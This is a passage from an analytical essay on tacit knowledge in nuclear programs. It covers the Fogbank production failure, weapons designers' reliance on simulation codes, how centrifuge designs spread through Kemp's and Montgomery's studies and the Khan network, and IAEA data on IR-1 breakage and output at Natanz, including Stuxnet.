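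In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the cost at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to reviving the substitute, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

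NNSA denied having lost the recipe and described the difficulties as normal for any complex new plant, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It conceded that the retirement of experienced staff had complicated the work. The agency had just embarrassed itself in front of Congress, so it had reason to prefer this version. Los Alamos's own journal, however, called its article on the episode "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

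It is unclear how much of the delay was due to forgetting. GAO mainly criticized the program's management. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time planned for relearning the process, and the whole program was delayed by almost exactly as long. NNSA had also stopped work at the pilot facility for a time because it spent the money elsewhere. In a post titled *Curating the Stockpile*, Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that wants eventual disarmament, argues that the agency needed only to give the problem some emphasis. That may understate the difficulty, but NNSA said it had been making good Fogbank since the spring of 2008, about a year after it discovered the fault.

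Fogbank is good evidence that organizations lose knowledge, but weaker evidence that the lost knowledge is hard to recover. Better record-keeping would have saved some of it, which suggests that a good part of it was what Collins calls relational. NNSA also had money, a pilot plant and several national laboratories, all of which a country starting from nothing would lack.

### Codes, tests and judgment

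Weapons laboratories have tried harder than most organizations to put what they know into software. Designers call their simulation programs "codes", and by the time of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews, a typical code had between 100,000 and a million lines. If a code could predict exactly how a weapon would behave, a newcomer with a copy might need little help from experienced designers.

The designers said that computer codes could not replace nuclear tests. All codes involve approximations, and one interviewee thought that they explained 95% of the physics at best and sometimes only half. The laboratories would not use a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. Even then, designers considered a prediction pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured energy, and a code sometimes gave the right answer for reasons they did not understand. According to Dennis,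 between 10 and 30% of American nuclear tests were done to check the codes rather than a particular weapon. Training robots in simulation has the same basic problem, although a failed robot trial costs far less than a failed nuclear test.

Knowing when to trust a code was a large part of what the designers called judgment. Dennis writes that it took about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. MacKenzie and Spinardi were told that designers took five years to become useful and ten to be fully trained. Training may have taken this long partly because designers had few chances to test their designs. One Livermore designer estimated that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule. Another difficulty was writing the knowledge down. One designer tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he could not. There were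 never many experienced designers. One interviewee estimated that there were about fifty good ones in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty in about 1976.

Judgment mattered in production too. Parts picked up small nicks and scratches, and scrapping or fully testing every one would have cost too much, so the plants sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which defects mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore was handling 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon. Collins's master baker makes a similar decision about an imperfect loaf, but he soon hears from customers if he is wrong, while a weapons designer might never find out.

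The three-year pause in US nuclear testing from 1958 showed the laboratories the risk of relying on computer codes. Interviewees recalled that confidence in the codes grew during the pause, especially among younger staff, as some of the senior people left. The codes were no less accurate than before, but fewer people were in a position to doubt them. After testing resumed, an experiment showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how one form of aging affected their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the stockpile.

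The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. The anthropologist Gusterson, who studied Livermore, describes scientists training successors to maintain devices that neither generation can test, and returning to results from the 1950s and 1960s that had been left in filing cabinets (Gusterson 2005). Even replacing the glue in an old weapon could make a design team nervous.

Simulation has improved a great deal since the interviews, and in the case of Fogbank it began to offer a way around the lost skill, though it did not recover it. In 2000 Los Alamos's models were not good enough to establish that a substitute would behave like the original material. By 2007 they had improved enough to give the laboratory more confidence, and it planned to certify the substitute by the end of 2009. But GAO also found that when NNSA refurbished another weapon, the B61 bomb, it assumed that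 modeling would be enough to get a component right and that physical tests would simply confirm the result. Some of the tests failed, and the schedule had left no time for failures.

### Interested witnesses and missing records

Much of this evidence comes from people who had something to gain from it. At the time of the interviews, the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, and one of their main arguments was that only experienced designers with regular tests could keep weapons reliable. The claim also made their jobs look indispensable. MacKenzie and Spinardi were aware of this, and replied that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge, and that the computing specialists did not claim their programs could replace it. This makes the evidence more credible, though all these people worked in, or had retired from, the same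 few institutions.

The designers had also spent their careers on advanced weapons with small margins for error, and they agreed that older, heavier designs were more forgiving. Like the program histories, their accounts may exaggerate how much skill a first bomb takes.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. The interviewers could not examine the designs that their subjects said required so much judgment. Government reviewers blacked out the main conclusions, the list of sources and most of the design description in the released version of the Nth Country report. Every weapons program since China's has been covert, so the detailed histories come from a few early programs, whose governments could assign thousands of people to the work.

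Some of the testimony is harder to attribute to self-interest. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff to discuss the laboratory's future. One of them worried that, without tests, many people would be willing to certify weapons on very little data, particularly their own designs. The discussion even included a suggestion that the country consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons if the laboratories could no longer test them, and the published record contains no objection. This may have been a way to press for more tests, but it would be an odd proposal from people concerned only with protecting their jobs.

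## Centrifuge programs with and without foreign designs

Few countries have designed nuclear weapons, but about twenty have run centrifuge programs, many of them officially for reactor fuel, so it is possible to compare teams that worked alone with teams that had foreign help. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), by Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, makes the broadest comparison. It concludes that nearly all states could build a basic gas centrifuge, even without foreign help or export-controlled goods. If this is right, the skill needed for a first working machine cannot be very scarce.

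Kemp described his sources in MIT News' *3 Questions* (2014). He used the histories of 21 programs, interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and an analysis of what the technology requires. He also drew on formerly secret American and British government studies, which supported his view.

Accounts of Kemp's article differ on how many of the 20 countries succeeded alone. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives 13, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) gives 14. The better figure is 14, because Kemp uses it in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). According to that chapter, 17 of the 20 started with small, simple machines, and 14 of those improved them without foreign help until they could make weapons material. Programs with known dates took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to get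 a basic design ready for mass production.

The American and British programs of 1960 never had more than 15 technical staff each, and by Kemp's account their engineers had modest educations and almost no relevant knowledge. Both still had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. For their first pilot plant, the British hired unskilled workers ("milkmen", in Kemp's account) to make the parts on an assembly line.

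These figures count against the view that centrifuges take rare skill. Weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they needed five years to become useful, whereas a team of centrifuge novices apparently needed about two years to produce a whole machine. Much of the gap is probably because the novices could learn from each crash.

### How the design spread

Programs without foreign assistance could still draw on foreign knowledge. Nearly all modern centrifuges descend from one Soviet design, so whether a program counts as "independent" depends partly on how that design spread.

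After the Second World War, the Soviet Union put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on centrifuges alongside its own. The group started from a failed American design and had a working machine by 1953. According to the National Security Archive, the captured scientists helped solve the problems that had sidelined the American project during the war. The Soviet Union sent them home in 1956, and they took their knowledge of the basic principles with them.

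Within about a year the design had reached three more countries. American intelligence officers interviewed one of the returning prisoners, and West Germany hired two of them to build centrifuges. Dutch designers met another former prisoner at a conference and learned the basic concepts in one long discussion.

At this point the knowledge was unwritten, at least outside the Soviet Union, and spread only when the people who had it travelled. But nobody could pass on a bodily skill in one conversation, so the Dutch probably gained what Collins calls relational knowledge, facts that they could have read if anyone had written them down. They were already designing centrifuges, which must have helped them understand what they heard.

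In 1958 the United States brought over one of the former prisoners, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, to rebuild the Soviet centrifuge, and he described the work in written reports. The US Atomic Energy Commission kept its own centrifuge research secret but released Zippe's reports, because it doubted that the design had much potential and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's work. In 1960 it changed its mind and persuaded other Western programs to keep their research secret, but it could not recall the reports it had already published.

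New programs then began in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil. Kemp found that almost all of them based their research on the American reports. Publication let strangers use what only a few people had known about the simple centrifuge, as the PCR machine later did to a greater extent for copying DNA. So most of Kemp's independent programs did have a foreign design, a published account of a simple machine, but no foreign engineer to explain it.

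That still counts against a strong version of the tacit-knowledge argument, which predicts that a team with only documents will struggle. But the two quickest examples are weaker evidence, because novices who can ask an expert have an advantage over novices with only a report. Zippe had been rebuilding the Soviet machine in the United States for about two years when the American program of 1960 began, and the American government deliberately passed the technology to Britain that year.

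Australia, which had no centrifuge tradition, is a better test. Its program began in 1965 with three people and never had more than six. It still got a small cascade working, though this took almost six years, longer than in any other independent program Kemp found. A larger team would presumably have been quicker.

Brazil shows that owning centrifuges is not enough to give a country a centrifuge program. According to the National Security Archive, by 1960 Brazil had owned a number of centrifuges for several years, yet Kemp dates its own program to 1979. Perhaps Brazilian engineers could not learn enough from the purchased machines, or nobody in authority had yet asked them to try.

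### Whether earlier practice helped

In 2017 Kemp published a follow-up that roughly measured how much earlier experience helped. Before the Soviet design became known, several countries had worked on an older type of centrifuge associated with the physicist Jesse Beams of the University of Virginia. Engineers who had spent years on it ought to have gained some general skill with fast-spinning rotors. If that skill carries over to the Soviet type, their countries should have mastered it sooner than countries that started from nothing.

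Kemp tested this with a regression, a standard method for estimating how one quantity changes with another. In its simplest form the model is

*T* = *a* + *bE*

where *T* is the number of months a country took to develop the Soviet type, and *E* is 1 if the country had worked on the older type first and 0 if it had not. The number *a* is then the average time for countries without the experience, and *b* is the difference that experience made. With only one yes-or-no factor, the method amounts to subtracting one group's average from the other's.

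Kemp estimated that experience shortened development by 0.3 months, plus or minus 11.8 months. The range runs from a saving of about twelve months to a delay of more than eleven, so he detected no benefit. He could not rule out a large one either, because twelve months is almost half the average development time. If the margin is one standard error, as is common in such reports, the 95% range would be about twice as wide.

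Kemp acknowledged that his method was somewhat simplistic because it ignored differences in how much each country wanted centrifuges and in the technology available at the time. He would have liked to compare development times with each country's industrial strength, but he would also have had to account for how much priority each government gave the project, and he had neither staff numbers nor budgets for most programs. Any reasonable set of substitute measures would probably have needed more variables than there were programs.

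An average close to zero could also result from gains and losses that cancel out. Practice with an old design teaches habits that may be wrong for a new one. Wilhelm Groth, then West Germany's leading centrifuge engineer, dismissed the Soviet design that later replaced his own kind of machine. Some experienced teams may have handled rotors better than beginners but lost months because they were reluctant to give up what they knew.

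### Pakistan and the Khan network

A few governments got their designs privately instead. Most of them dealt with A. Q. Khan, who left the Netherlands in 1975 with centrifuge drawings and a list of the companies that supplied parts. Khan built a network to buy equipment for Pakistan's enrichment program and later used it to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kemp adds that Khan possibly sold to China and offered the technology to Iraq and Syria.

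Pakistan already had a small centrifuge effort when Khan's drawings arrived, and its engineers had planned to build a simple machine. The drawings showed an advanced one that was much harder to make. Montgomery notes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it. Pakistan dropped the simple machine for Khan's and had to rework all its enrichment plans.

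The drawings lacked key manufacturing specifications. They also omitted the designers' reasons for their choices, so Pakistani engineers could not tell which features they could safely change. Kemp argues that the missing specifications would have given some sign of how difficult the machine was. With complete drawings, Pakistan might have foreseen the trouble and kept to its original plan.

Its engineers made compromises that removed the advantages of the advanced design. According to Kemp, the finished machine performed worse than the simple ones that independent programs usually built. He estimates that it took six years to complete.

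Poor organization added to Pakistan's difficulties. The enrichment program competed with a separate plutonium program, and hardly anyone supervised Khan. Pakistan's industry could not make many of the parts, so Khan needed a network of foreign suppliers.

Pakistan had help from foreign engineers as well as drawings. The engineers were Canadian, Dutch, Swiss, British and, above all, German. Its program therefore doesn't show what a country can do with documents alone, although it is often presented as if it did. The program succeeded, and by around 1983, according to an estimate that Kemp cites, it could make enough uranium for about one bomb every two years.

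### Libya and Iran

Libya and Iran bought the design that had given Pakistan so much trouble. The design they received was again incomplete, and Montgomery describes the hardware that came with it as used and broken parts for a weak machine, supplied without quality control. Khan later said his customers lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an obvious interest in blaming them, but Kemp and Montgomery agree with him about Libya.

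Libya had tried to develop centrifuges before it met Khan but had made no progress. Kemp argues that Libya failed because it could not organize a stable development program, either before or after Khan's help. By late 2003 it had collected much of the technology it needed, but Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the International Atomic Energy Agency, still described the program as "in the very initial stages of development". That December, after secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi gave up the program.

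Iran also had a centrifuge program before Khan became involved. Kemp thinks contact with the black market may have brought Iran, Libya and Iraq more money and support from their political leaders, even where the technical information was poor. Iran's first cascade came 19 years after it received the blueprints. Its engineers eventually realized the original design was bad, but Montgomery reports that they did not test a centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

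Iran and Libya bought from the same supplier and started with the same flawed design, so comparing them comes fairly close to holding the documents constant. Iran eventually built a working enrichment plant, though its machines kept breaking, while Libya never built one. The difference must lie largely in the recipients. Iran had more engineers and worked on the problem for longer.

Montgomery suggests that Libya may also have wanted a bargaining chip as much as a bomb, in which case weak motivation partly explains its failure. Libya also had little time to use Khan's equipment. Khan was already shipping it by 2000, but Gaddafi gave up the program only a few years later, at a stage when Iran had little to show either. The strongest evidence against Libya is its long record before the shipments, since its program had run for about 16 years before American intelligence detected it.

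### Iraq and South Africa

Kemp judges that Iraq and South Africa were the only two recipients whose foreign help was good enough and early enough to bring forward the date by which they could have had a useful centrifuge capability. Both got this help from highly experienced German engineers, not from Khan. Kemp thinks hands-on guidance from such people, together with well-annotated design documents, is the kind of help that can really speed up a program.

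This is the best evidence in Kemp's comparison for the value of tacit knowledge. Khan's customers had drawings of a machine that none of their people had ever made work, while Iraq had advisers who knew from experience what goes wrong. Montgomery stresses that recipients of stolen plans did not know why the designers had made their choices, which an engineer on site can explain whenever the question comes up.

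But annotations can also answer some of it, and a note explaining why a part has a certain shape is explicit knowledge. Since the people and the annotated documents arrived together, nobody can say how much of the acceleration was due to each. If the notes accounted for most of it, the German engineers mainly contributed information that a thief could have copied.

Iraq's outcome is also hard to interpret. After the Israeli raid on its reactor, Iraq turned to centrifuges and hid the program so well that outsiders learned of it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The war ended the work before it was clear whether the machines would have made enough uranium for a bomb. In his MIT News interview, Kemp named Iraq, along with Libya, as a country possibly held back by its own political and bureaucratic institutions. So foreign experts may have sped up a program that Iraq's own government was slowing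 down, as Hymans's account of frightened and divided Iraqi scientists also suggests.

South Africa's case is less informative than it might be because its staff already had experience enriching uranium by a different process, which produced the uranium for its nuclear weapons. South Africa says it also had an early centrifuge program, but Kemp found no published information to support that.

### North Korea

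North Korea did better with Khan's help than his other customers did. It chose a later, better Pakistani design and moved quickly to make the parts itself, which Montgomery thinks it was probably doing by 2009. Iran and Libya depended on foreign parts for much longer.

Better judgment may explain this, but better teaching may too. North Koreans visited Pakistan after the Pakistanis had spent years getting a difficult design to work. The visitors could have seen and asked about things that drawings don't show. How much they learned is unknown outside the two countries. American officials long suspected a North Korean centrifuge program because of the visits and some purchases, but could not confirm that it went beyond curiosity until North Korea revealed it.

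The program came too late to affect North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium. Montgomery accepts that the program has since helped the country build a larger stockpile.

### Whether the designs caused the delays

Montgomery, a political scientist, has argued for more than a decade that nuclear assistance can hold back the country that receives it, including in a 2013 chapter, "Stop Helping Me". This contradicts the usual view that Khan made it possible for anyone to get the bomb. Matthew Kroenig, for instance, counted at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, and argued that such transfers speed up the spread of weapons.

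In Montgomery's account, a country that acquires a technology must still put it into production, which takes tacit knowledge, a suitable industry and the capacity to absorb something new. It must then fit the technology into the rest of its program, where bad government or dependence on foreign parts can stop it. Meanwhile, other countries respond with export controls, surveillance and sabotage. A transfer may fail at any of these points, and Montgomery applies the same reasoning to newer technologies such as 3-D printing and AI.

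His most striking evidence is a comparison he takes from Kemp. Pakistan took six years, while countries that developed simpler machines on their own took an average of two. This suggests that Khan's drawings delayed Pakistan by four years.

The comparison is seriously flawed because the countries built different machines. Pakistan had drawings and spent six years on a difficult centrifuge, while the others worked mostly from published reports and spent two years on easy ones. Isolating the effect of the drawings would require a country with Pakistan's resources that attempted the difficult machine without them, and there is no clear example. The drawings may well have saved Pakistan time on that machine, but they also tempted it to build such a difficult one in the first place.

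The harm therefore came partly from a lack of judgment. An experienced centrifuge engineer might have advised Pakistan not to use the drawings. Pakistan lacked people who could tell that a design was too difficult for them to build. That ability is a kind of tacit knowledge, though not the manual skill that "golden hands" suggests.

Selection also complicates the comparison. Governments that can build centrifuges themselves have little reason to deal with smugglers, so the countries that bought designs were probably weaker from the start. Montgomery similarly observes that those who seek assistance are often the least able to use it. Kemp's independent group includes Sweden, Italy and Japan, which would probably have outperformed Pakistan and Libya on most engineering projects in the 1970s. But it also includes China and India, so wealth cannot be the whole explanation. Australia was rich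 and worked unaided, yet it took about as long as Pakistan, if a small working cascade is comparable to a finished design.

The disagreement is over what the recipients would have achieved alone. Kemp writes that the programs in Pakistan and Iran would almost certainly have succeeded on their own, which would mean that Khan delayed Pakistan by several years. A presentation titled *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues instead that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and so relied on illicit purchases. On that view, Khan gave Pakistan a capability it would not otherwise have had, and six years was quick.

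Kemp has the better evidence that the simple machine was feasible, since small teams elsewhere had built it. "Almost certainly" still seems too strong. Pakistan had started on a simple machine, but that doesn't show it would have finished one, and Libya also had its own program before its contact with Khan.

Montgomery's argument about exposure is stronger. Khan's customers all used the same parts, so an intelligence agency that learned to recognize them could follow several programs at once. American and British agents penetrated the network so thoroughly that in 2003 they tracked a shipment to Libya from the factory and had the ship intercepted. Knowledge of the common design also helped the people who sabotaged Iran's plant. Kemp agrees that Khan led investigators to his customers, and notes that most American intelligence on Libya concerned its purchases, with little about what was happening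 inside the country.

A government that gives up after being caught has not failed for lack of skill, so these delays should not count as evidence for tacit knowledge. They also do not quite justify Montgomery's conclusion that the spread of centrifuges turned out to be a success for nonproliferation. That may be true of Libya, but North Korea is making bomb material with a design that came from Khan.

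### The ability to run a development program

Kemp and Montgomery largely agree on what separates success from failure. Kemp believes that almost any country can build centrifuges, while Montgomery emphasizes the many obstacles, but they are mostly describing different machines and different buyers.

Kemp told MIT News that one hard part for a state is still knowing how to run a research and development program. Montgomery writes that a recipient needs money, organizational maturity and the ability to focus and experiment, among other things. He also cites research finding that personal dictatorships, other than military ones, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often. Hymans reached a similar conclusion about weapons programs as a whole.

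Running such a program means deciding which design to attempt, noticing early when work is going badly, and getting honest reports from engineers whose machines keep breaking. Some of this is in management textbooks. Much of it resembles Collins's collective knowledge, since it depends on how the members of a particular group deal with one another, so a set of drawings can't convey it. The German engineers in Iraq could share their experience of rotors, but they couldn't change how Iraqi officials treated bad news.

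If this is the real barrier, it will matter for only a small subset of the countries that might want weapons, according to Kemp. But it may matter a good deal for the governments that worry other countries most, because several of them are badly run.

The two scholars draw different lessons for policy. Montgomery favors export controls and better monitoring, which he believes have worked in combination with the recipients' own weaknesses. Kemp thinks governments rely too much on controls and should pay more attention to why states want weapons. He would still keep export controls, and according to Nextgov he accepts that they help keep advanced centrifuges from spreading and can add to the internal difficulties of countries like Libya and Iraq. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, concludes from Kemp's article that controls also make states spend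 time on troubleshooting that a supplier might have spared them.

Kemp suggests that if smugglers mostly sell bad designs and attract spies, shutting them down could push future programs toward working alone, which in his comparison was both faster and harder to detect.

### Missing failures and unfinished plants

Kemp warns other analysts against learning only from the latest countries to seek weapons, because choosing cases by their outcome can mislead about causes. His own comparison has a related weakness, because it includes only countries that acquired centrifuges. A government that put four engineers to work in 1970 and quietly gave up after two years of rotor crashes would probably not be among the twenty, and its absence would make centrifuges look easier than they are. The United States did not learn about the Soviet Union's centrifuge plants until some 34 years after the first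 large one opened, so such a small effort could easily have escaped notice.

"Acquired" is also a loose standard. The twenty countries include Libya, although Kemp says that its program never succeeded.

Much of the evidence comes from people describing their own work. A technical director may prefer to remember that the team managed alone, and to date the project's start from when it began to go well. Both would make independent development look more common and quicker. Kemp's account of Khan's faulty drawings rests partly on what the program's former head and its chief scientist said. Pakistani engineers who had wanted the simpler machine and lost the argument would have had good reason to play down the value of what Khan brought. Several kinds of witness in different countries tell roughly the same story about the drawings, which makes it more believable, but hardly any of them were neutral.

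The largest uncertainty is what happened after the machine worked. Kemp's 25 months end when a design is ready for mass production. A country that wants a bomb must then make thousands of copies, connect them and keep them running for months or years. Kemp considers this a bigger job but a technically easier one. The British milkmen's assembly-line work supports him on manufacturing, but it isn't evidence about operation, which requires deciding what to do when a cascade behaves unexpectedly.

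Few of the independent programs provide enough evidence to settle the question. Australia never built a full-size plant, so its engineers showed only that they could run a small cascade. The Soviet Union, which had an experienced nuclear industry, had its machine in 1953 and opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957. Those four years are about twice the average time that independent programs took to develop a machine, though some of the time must have been spent on construction. There is a fuller record of the later stage for Iran, because inspectors regularly counted the machines at its Natanz plant and measured how much enriched uranium they produced.

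## Centrifuge breakage and cascade performance at Natanz

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored Natanz to make sure that no uranium went missing. They recorded how much gas entered and left the cascades, how enriched it was and how many centrifuges were operating, and the agency reported these figures several times a year. Pakistan and North Korea have published nothing comparable, and commercial companies treat the output of their machines as a trade secret. The IAEA's reports on Natanz are therefore the best public record of what happens when a country has a working centrifuge and tries to run thousands of them.

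The record describes the plant as a whole. Barzashka and Oelrich explained in Nuclear Engineering International that the IAEA does not collect data on a centrifuge's output because it accepts that this information is commercially sensitive. Analysts have to divide the plant's total separative work by the number of machines, and the resulting average does not show which machines did badly or why.

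### The first cascades

Iran resumed enrichment in early 2006. It fed gas to a single centrifuge on February 11, to a group of 10 on February 15 and to a group of 20 the following week. In March it began testing a complete cascade of 164 centrifuges. The next cascade did not start until October.

Shire and Albright (2007), in *Iran's Centrifuges*, used IAEA figures to estimate how much of these machines' capacity Iran was using. They were writing for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group founded by Albright, a former weapons inspector. Between mid-August 2006 and mid-February 2007, the two cascades took in 100 kilograms of uranium gas. At the maximum rate Aghazadeh gave in an interview, they could have taken in about 450 kilograms, so Iran used about 22% of their capacity. That is equivalent to running them five hours a day, although cascades normally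 run continuously.

Shire and Albright thought Iran was making steady progress, perhaps with fewer technical problems than other experts believed. Their own figures give some reason to doubt this, because consumption per cascade barely changed over those six months. But some of the delay may have been political, since the European Union was offering Iran incentives to give up enrichment while the second cascade stood unfinished that summer.

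Iran built more cascades before it had mastered one. By late 2007, it was enriching uranium with 18 cascades, totaling nearly 3,000 machines, in a much larger plant at the same site, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2023).

### Breakage as routine

Nearly all of these machines were IR-1s, Iran's copy of the Pakistani centrifuge that it got from Khan. Officials close to the IAEA said that IR-1s could fail at a rate of 10% a year, as Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported. For a single cascade, that means

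164 × 0.10 ≈ 16 failures a year

or about one every three weeks. If failures are independent and occur at a steady rate, the chance that a cascade gets through a given month without any is *e*^(−16.4/12), or about 25%. A plant with 4,000 machines running would lose more than one a day.

At that rate, replacing machines is part of normal operation, unlike at Urenco. Iran designed the plant so that workers could replace them quickly. Frequent breakage made Iran's uranium more expensive, but it also gave technicians hundreds of chances a year to practice installing centrifuges and starting them up. Iran had enough machines to keep enriching despite the losses.

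Albright and Stricker (2011) estimated in *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* that about 2,000 IR-1s had broken at the plant since 2007. About half of these broke in a single episode. A 10% failure rate would roughly account for the other thousand, given that Iran usually had 3,000 to 5,000 machines enriching.

### The losses of 2009 and 2010

The episode came just after the plant reached its largest size yet. In November 2009, inspectors counted 8,692 installed centrifuges, though fewer than half were enriching uranium. Over the next few months, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of them. At the normal breakage rate, a plant running 4,000 machines would take two and a half years to lose that many.

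Most of the visible problems were in the second of the plant's large units, each of which held 18 cascades. The number of cascades enriching in that unit had already fallen from 12 in June 2009 to six in November when inspectors found, early in 2010, that Iran had disconnected 11.

Yet while these losses were going on, the plant's production of low-enriched uranium rose from 86 to 117 kilograms a month with one fewer cascade enriching, according to calculations by the Institute for Science and International Security. In *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, Albright and Walrond (2011) suggest that the surviving machines had been the better ones all along. If so, the loss of the worst machines raised average performance, which could have happened without anyone becoming more skilled.

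Albright and Walrond also estimated the output per machine over nearly four years, in separative work units (SWU). Where the table gives a range, the number of machines changed during the period.

| Period | SWU per machine per year | State of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007–May 2008 | 0.43–0.47 | First cascades starting up |
| May–August 2008 | 0.69–0.80 | Expanding |
| February–May 2009 | 0.49–0.62 | Nearly 5,000 machines enriching by the end |
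| August–October 2009 | 0.55–0.64 | Number enriching falls to about 3,900 |
| November 2009–January 2010 | 0.88–0.92 | About 1,000 machines replaced around this time |
| May–August 2010 | 0.90–0.92 | Steady |
| May–August 2011 | 0.74 | About 6,000 machines enriching |

The decline in 2011 meant that Iran needed more centrifuges to make the same amount of product. It used 5,860 to make about 150 kilograms a month, when about 4,820 would have been enough at the previous year's performance. It also used more natural uranium per kilogram of product. Albright and Walrond noted that the average fell as Iran brought the damaged unit back into operation, which fits their explanation for the earlier rise.

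Output per machine rose, fell, nearly doubled and fell again in less than four years, which does not look like a learning curve. At least some of this variation came from changes in which machines were running.

### The dispute over Iran's competence

Albright's institute spent much of 2009 and 2010 arguing about these figures with Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Both sides were estimating

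*w* = *W* / (*N* × *t*)

where *w* is the output per machine, *W* is the separative work done by the whole plant, *N* is the number of machines and *t* is the time in years. They disagreed about *W* and *N*.

Barzashka and Oelrich's *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis* (2009) put *w* at 0.44 SWU. For *W*, it used measurements that inspectors had calibrated independently between November 2008 and October 2009. Albright's institute relied on Iran's logbooks, which slightly understated the uranium fed into the cascades and overstated the product by more. The institute estimated 0.6 to 0.7 SWU, but considered even that too low because many of the machines that inspectors listed were probably broken or not enriching. It thought 1.0 to 1.5 SWU was reasonable for new cascades.

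Barzashka and Oelrich replied that this would matter only if at least half of the listed machines were idle. They asked whether the Iranians waited for inspectors to arrive before turning on their centrifuges.

FAS had better data on what the plant produced. Its way of counting also suits the question of skill, because an operator's job includes keeping centrifuges from sitting idle. Albright's institute was trying to estimate what Iran could achieve with a new cascade that worked properly, which matters more for predicting how fast a new plant could make uranium for a bomb. The institute's suspicion about idle machines looks more justified in hindsight, because the plant later produced more uranium with fewer centrifuges.

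Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010) lists 33 published estimates of the IR-1's capacity, beginning with 7 to 15 SWU in March 2003 and falling below 1 by 2009. Joshua Pollack, who compiled the list, found that the estimates dropped in bursts as new information came out. The following month, he reported in Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010) that Albright's institute now estimated 0.5 to 1.0 SWU, which largely overlapped with FAS's range of 0.44 to 0.88.

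The dispute resumed in July, when the *Financial Times* quoted Oelrich as saying that Iran's centrifuges were working at only 20% efficiency. In *What is Iran's competence in operating centrifuges?*, Albright, Brannan and Stricker (2010) replied that the machines were now averaging 0.9 SWU. Iran's target appeared to be between 1.36 and 2 SWU, so they put the efficiency at 45 to 66%. They concluded that "it is a mistake to believe that Iran is incompetent".

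Much of this disagreement arose because the estimates covered different periods. FAS's 0.44 SWU is 22% of a 2 SWU target and the institute's 0.9 SWU is 45%, but FAS's figure describes 2009 and the institute's describes the spring of 2010. FAS soon raised its assessment. A January 2011 study by Barzashka, described in Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010*, found that the machines were performing about 60% better than a year earlier, which would be about 0.7 SWU if she started from 0.44.

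Both percentages depend on a target that the IR-1 may never have been able to reach, so neither measures competence. Albright and colleagues had more direct evidence from Iran's pilot plant, where in 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to almost 20% for the first time, with no apparent delay or loss of efficiency. This surprised them, and it suggests that the operators had learned something about running cascades, whatever the quality of their machines.

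### Why the output cannot show the cause

Inexperience is the explanation most relevant to tacit knowledge, and it predicts that performance should improve with practice. Performance hardly improved after 2010. By 2015, IR-1s occasionally reached 1 SWU a year or slightly better, according to the Washington Institute, a think tank. Ten years later, Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025) still put the average at about 0.8. Operators who had run the same machine for nearly two decades were presumably no longer inexperienced, so something else was probably limiting its performance. Iran also had less reason to improve the IR-1 once it had better models, and the machines' aging may have offset any gains from the operators' experience.

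A poor design would explain the plateau. Albright and Walrond trace the IR-1 through Pakistan to a Dutch centrifuge that also broke too often. The Dutch were among the most experienced centrifuge engineers, so Iran's breakages don't by themselves show that its operators were clumsy. More operating skill, whether from a veteran or from software, might have kept more IR-1s running, but it would not have made the IR-1 a good machine.

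Defective parts are another possible cause of the breakage. Iran has said that Khan's network offered it drawings of a second model to make up for supplying defective components. Iranian factories may have made faulty parts too. Albright and colleagues considered whether poor manufacturing could explain the losses of 2009 and 2010, but thought it would be unusual for a second batch of machines to be worse than the first. Poor manufacturing also would not explain why those machines took so long to fail.

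Stuxnet, a piece of sabotage software, reached Iran's nuclear sites at about that time. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in 2010 that software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges, while the head of its atomic agency said Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm. In December 2010, Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the loss of about a thousand centrifuges but said that questions remained. Less than a year later, Albright and Walrond stated as fact that it had destroyed about a thousand. They added that it might have shortened the lives of other machines, in which case sabotage also caused some of the weaker performance of 2011.

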